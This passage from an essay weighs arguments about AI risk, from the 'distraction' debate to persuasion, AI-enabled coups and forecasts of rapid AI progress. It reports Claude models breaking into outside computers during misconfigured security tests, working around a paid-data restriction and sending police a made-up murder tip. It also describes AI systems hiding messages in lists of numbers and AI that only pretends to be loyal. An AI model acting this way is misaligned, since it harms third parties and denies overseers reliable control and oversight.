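Klenske (2025) reports in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* that she also spoke to radiologists in Chicago that week, where she called her nightmare "less Terminator and more Big Brother". Some teachers now require students to write essays on camera, and she warned that whole societies might similarly turn to centralised surveillance if no document or video can be trusted.

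Big Brother is a striking choice because in 2017 Tufekci called Orwell's *1984* the wrong dystopia and warned of hidden control instead. In the newer version, people can see the camera and accept it because they need a way to prove that they are honest, or human. Her argument therefore no longer depends on the doubtful claim that people resist any control they can see.

It also changes who is to blame. The students, job applicants and lawyers who make the old forms of proof unreliable are mostly not powerful, and few mean harm. Powerful people get involved later, when somebody has to run whatever replaces those forms of proof. According to Fulbright's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), Tufekci warned in June 2026 that checks such as iris scans could leave a handful of technology companies holding billions of people's biometric records.

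In the same lecture she said that the public was being sold "a human on a chip" when AI was really "a useful toaster". She meant that it does predictable tasks well but struggles with open-ended ones, such as complicated customer service. The comparison has aged badly. Three months later even Merchant, who thinks extinction fears are misplaced, was writing about AI systems that had hacked companies. But Tufekci's warning about trust can be right even if her doubts about AGI are wrong, because easy forgery undermines proof whether AI stalls or goes on to outdo people at everything.

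Her lectures have also come closer to the distraction argument. Her claim that people are having the wrong nightmares implies that their attention is misplaced. But extinction is only one of the nightmares she means. In the Fulbright lecture, she complained chiefly about the focus on lost jobs, which is itself a near-term worry.

### Does talk of takeover distract?

The economist Daron Acemoglu made Tufekci's comparison in the Washington Post in 2021. He wrote that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now", pointed to unemployment and surveillance, and concluded that they should stop worrying about evil superintelligence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that the conclusion does not follow. He argued that climate change is making hurricanes worse now,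 and nobody takes that as a reason to dismiss the danger of famine in 2100.

Alexander is right about the logic, but his case that long-term worries don't crowd out present ones is weaker. He called the two "naturally aligned" and gave the example of research into how AI systems reach their decisions. Such research could reveal how a parole algorithm treats prisoners today, and later whether a far more capable system is hiding its goals. The example shows that some work serves both causes, but not that most does. Alexander then admitted that he tends to put down research on the risks of present-day AI, which suggests that the two can compete.

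The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Depending on the experiment, everyone then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

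The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. If people had a fixed supply of worry, this concern should have fallen. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

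In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, indistinguishable from zero. Reading about existential risks may therefore make present harms seem slightly less serious, but the evidence is weak.

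These experiments show how reading a few headlines affects people's ratings. A respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a minister with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

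People who make such choices have certainly heard about existential risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that made the distraction argument, notes that the subject had come up in the White House and Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. O'Sullivan adds that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up an institute whose mandate centres on extreme risks.

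Both examples show governments attending to future dangers, but not that they would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared, so anyone who thinks the order was holding back labour protection could check whether that protection has improved since the order was revoked.

Swoboda and colleagues reviewed this kind of evidence and found little support for the distraction argument. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than talk of doom does. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since work such as cleaning biased training data may do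 nothing to prevent a takeover. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so he isn't neutral in this dispute. Their evidence also has the same gap as O'Sullivan's, because a list of the laws that passed can't show which laws would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Lobbying is harder still to study, and the charge is different. Gebru speaks of regulatory capture, and Lazar and colleagues warn that rules against future rogue AI would cement the power of today's leading companies. This could happen even if everyone kept present harms in mind. Testing it would mean comparing what companies tell the public with what they ask of legislators. Swoboda and colleagues object that frightening people about your own product is a strange way to avoid regulation, and that tobacco and energy companies did the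 opposite. That is a fair objection to the idea that the warnings are a ruse, but companies could still welcome strict rules for machines that don't exist yet while resisting them for the ones they sell.

In April 2023 Merchant wrote a column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be", which he discussed with Hendrix (2023) in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*. In September 2026 he still accused the industry of "doom marketing", but he now thought that the fear of extinction might strengthen the movement against big technology companies. Lennard's examples of that movement, the opposition to data centres and the bans on AI in classrooms, were spreading before Coxon resigned. If the fear of extinction now brings them new supporters, it will have drawn attention to near-term harms rather than away from them.

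## How people worried about AI takeover replied

Prominent writers on AI takeover don't appear to have answered Tufekci's 2017 talk by name, but they have replied to arguments like hers. They accept more of her premises than one might expect and mostly dispute how she ranks the dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its risks, expects companies to use what chatbots remember about people mainly to keep them engaged, as social media companies did. In *AI Companion Piece*, he called this "far from my biggest concern" but still "a very real concern".

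### A takeover without robots

Tufekci set aside the fear of "humanoid robots run amok", but people who worry about takeover had also been trying to dispel it. Before the talk, the Future of Life Institute had a web page that listed the fear of robots as a myth about AI. The institute argued that a misaligned system much more intelligent than people would need no body, only an internet connection. It could make money on financial markets, then pay people or trick them into doing physical tasks. If that is right, premise 5 can be true of robots and still have little bearing on takeover.

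This was speculation in 2017, and there are now small examples of the parts, though not of the whole. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, whose title plays on a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes AI agents (systems that act on their own) running Twitter accounts and vending machines. Some have persuaded people to give them a lot of money. AI systems have also passed information to each other hidden in what looked like a plain list of numbers, though the information was only a favourite animal.

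Talking people out of money is far from taking control of a society. Hired helpers can gossip or refuse, banks can freeze accounts, and someone can usually switch the agent off. The institute's argument depends on a system planning well enough to get around all these obstacles, which none of these agents has done. The persuasion experiments don't settle the matter. Most of a chatbot's effect on opinions fades within months, but a system can hire a courier without changing the courier's opinions.

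In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nobody can test such stories. That is a fair complaint about the version in which the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, because good behaviour today fits both that story and the one in which AI is safe. But people can test whether AI systems can act through the internet and through other people, and the agents are early results. The critics published the piece on the website of their own company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer.

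### The feed as a misaligned system

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took Tufekci's main example and used it as a reason to worry about misaligned AI. The argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* runs roughly as follows:

1. A company sets its software to choose posts that get as many clicks as possible.
2. The software can do this by learning what each person likes and showing them more of it.
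3. It can also do it by changing what people like. Someone with predictable tastes clicks more, because the software wastes fewer posts on them.
4. Software that learns by trial and error which sequences of posts earn the most clicks may therefore learn to make people more predictable.
5. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software may push people towards extremes.

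Nobody has to intend this, and the software needs no concept of politics or of a mind.

Suppose a moderate clicks on 10 of every 100 political posts and a committed partisan clicks on 30. It takes 200 increasingly angry posts to turn the moderate into a partisan, and the moderate clicks on only 5 in every 100 of those. The software gets 10 clicks from those posts instead of 20. Afterwards it gets 20 more clicks per 100 posts than it did before, so it makes up the 10 lost clicks after 50 posts.

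The calculation works only if the software optimizes for later clicks as well as the next one, because otherwise it would never take an early loss. Tufekci had a simpler guess about YouTube, which was that extreme videos held people's attention straight away. The X experiment found that a feed can have lasting effects on its users, but it did not show that they became easier to predict, or that the software had learned to make them so. Russell, like Chollet, described something a feed could do.

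Russell and Tufekci nearly agree about the feed itself. She told her audience that "we're growing intelligence that we don't truly understand", and she thought the good intentions of the people in charge were beside the point. But they disagree in substance about what would make the feed safe. If a charity ran the platform, sold no ads, let no demagogue buy access, and set the software to maximise how satisfied users said they were, Tufekci's most concrete demand would be fully met. Russell would still expect trouble, because the software could raise its score by making people easier to satisfy. He would also expect the trouble to get worse as the software became more capable, whoever owned it. Tufekci's remark about intelligence that people don't understand is close to Russell's concern, but her remedies are mostly about incentives and owners.

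One answer to Russell is that the feed did what its owner wanted. Clicks made money, so the system was quite well aligned with the company but not with its users, which is closer to Tufekci's account. The company could also change the system. YouTube altered its recommendations in 2019, and the software did not prevent the change. A takeover requires a system that people cannot correct. The feed is evidence that a badly chosen goal can do harm for years before anyone fixes it, but not that an uncorrectable system is coming.

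Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, warned about social media at TED in the same year as Tufekci. Eight years later, Harris (2025) returned to warn about AI in *The Narrow Path*, and blamed the damage from social media on people's failure to face its downsides honestly.

### Persuasion as a route to catastrophe

Some people who worry about AI takeover have asked whether persuasion alone could do lasting damage on that scale. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, considered software that produces the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and audience. He thought the tools would improve slowly, defences would improve too, and people's collective reasoning would get somewhat worse, but he did not expect the software to drive the world insane.

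In the discussion that followed, he suggested that many people would use the tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs. Unlike the danger Tufekci describes, this would require neither a demagogue nor hidden influence. He thought even an effect of a few percentage points would matter to society.

Kokotajlo's essay was subtitled *AI takeover without AGI or agency?*, and a reader asked what made this a takeover. To the reader, it seemed more like a way for some people to gain power over others, or a condition that would make other disasters more likely. Kokotajlo replied that the wording had been a mistake, though he still saw a resemblance to a takeover if an ideology used AI to entrench itself and conquer the world. He was right to give up the label, because if a movement wins by using AI to convert everyone, people with human goals are still in charge, however bad those goals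 are.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, compared the two dangers in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She thought the effects of existing social media persuasion were "probably overblown", partly for an evolutionary reason. If strangers could easily manipulate people into acting against their interests, our ancestors would have suffered badly for it, so people should have evolved to resist most easy tricks. Friends and partners influence people far more than adverts do, but this takes years of someone's time, which AI could provide to everyone.

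Barnes described three systems this might produce:

| System | What it would do to about half of the people who used it | Chance that it is feasible well before AI can plan strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | After some months, have as much influence on their opinions as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Win their trust on questions they can't check, and filter their news | 30% |
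| Highly competent persuader | Make them trust it above all other sources for the next few days, even though they know it may be lying | 15% |

"Well before" meant at least a year. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". She also estimated the cost of training. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people for 5 million hours of conversation with an AI, or 30 million ten-minute chats, and after each chat they could report whether their views had changed.

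In this account, the catastrophe is that ideas stop changing. Ideological groups already try to spread their beliefs and keep their members, and highly persuasive AI would make them better at both. The result could be a stable authoritarian state, or groups so isolated from one another that they can't cooperate against other dangers. As with Russell's feed, nobody needs to plan this. Barnes pointed out that training a chatbot on customers' ratings tends to produce one that tells customers what they want to hear.

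Even so, Barnes put the threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of that from ordinary misalignment. Once an AI can plan strategically, persuasion is just one of its tools. This reverses Tufekci's ranking and gives a rough estimate of the difference. But the ratio depends on how likely misalignment is to end in disaster. Someone who thinks that very unlikely could accept everything Barnes wrote about persuasion and still agree with Tufekci.

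Later experiments support Barnes's view that conversation persuades better than adverts. They give less support to the idea that an assistant could quietly shape its users' opinions, though the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment was not a companion to the people it talked to. The two camps agree more about what to do than their rankings of the dangers suggest. Barnes expected most work against manipulation to help with misalignment too. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls the focus on rogue AI potentially harmful, but it also argues that work on present dangers can reduce long-term ones.

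### Rulers who no longer need people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts premise 3, that people in power will use AI to gain more of it, and takes it much further than Tufekci did. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Tufekci's authoritarian uses persuasion to secure their cooperation, but Forethought argues that a ruler could replace them with sufficiently advanced AI.

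This could happen openly if, during a crisis, a head of state insisted that military robots obey the commander-in-chief and nobody had time to settle what they should do if an order was illegal. It could also happen in secret. The head of an AI company might replace the staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until the army had tested and bought systems with the same hidden loyalty. The plotters wouldn't need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep the other troops from intervening. Afterwards a general strike would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work.

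Such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue the same goals into the distant future. That permanent tyranny may count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Nielsen (2025) argues more generally in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligent AI would confer, and that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly concluded that there is no existential risk. Someone can therefore agree with Tufekci that powerful people are the danger and still fear an existential catastrophe.

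This is also awkward for Tufekci's 2014 argument that control by seduction works better than control by fear, because a ruler who can replace the population has much less need to seduce it. Propaganda might help such a ruler gain power, and Forethought mentions it, but the persuasion architecture is no longer the main danger.

The scenario also needs much technology that doesn't exist. Forethought says all its risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and its military examples depend on obedient machines that can fully replace soldiers. The argument that a takeover is distant because AI won't get that far therefore applies to these coups too. The coups may also be easier to prevent. Forethought thinks measures such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers could make the risk very low if work starts early.

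A human coup can also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought argues that if the plotters rely on AI that only pretends to be loyal, their coup might succeed for a while before the AI takes power from them.

### Whether the threat is still distant

The remaining premise is premise 5, that the threat is distant. Few people would have asked Tufekci to defend it in 2017, but the evidence in 2026 makes it much harder to assume.

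METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI development at one leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

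The estimate is uncertain. The main calculation gave 1.9 times the old rate, but other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Outsiders can't check the most important part, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

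Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the estimate to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By then, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

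Lifland and colleagues' key input is that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This number can be derived from METR's figures, since 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. They also used several other methods, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028, but these share some of the same evidence. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, and they could not say with confidence why it had been wrong.

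Their dates have moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that shift by a year or more within months are a poor basis both for planning around 2027 in particular and for calling the danger distant.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, makes fun of the group's dates in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He quotes the ending of an earlier scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, then points out that 2027, the forecasters' most likely year, is about six weeks away. But *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the forecasters' most likely year for building AGI, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030.

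Pinker made a better objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, that being intelligent is not the same as wanting to dominate. Faster progress doesn't answer it. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, but that claim is separate from their forecast, and measuring speed can't support it. The METR evaluators who found the acceleration agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

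The usual answer to Pinker is that an AI can be dangerous without wanting power, if it pursues a task and treats people's restrictions as obstacles. Some small incidents at Anthropic bear on this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

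Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. In the oddest case, a small model had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it sent in a made-up tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The page contained no description, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts. The tip ended up as spam. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and buying things but did not mention forms.

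These incidents are worrying more as evidence about how well companies supervise their models than as small takeovers, since none of the systems was trying to gain power or escape correction. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January that the company found only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The police didn't hear about the false tip for more than two months. If a company takes this long to notice what a model does openly, it would probably struggle to catch a model that hid its actions.

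Newport attributes the alarming behaviour of recent AI to reckless experiments by companies chasing superintelligence, and thinks ordinary safety rules would prevent it. The misconfigured tests fit that explanation well. But Newport also says these companies seem incapable of adopting such rules, and if so, they will be just as careless with more capable systems.
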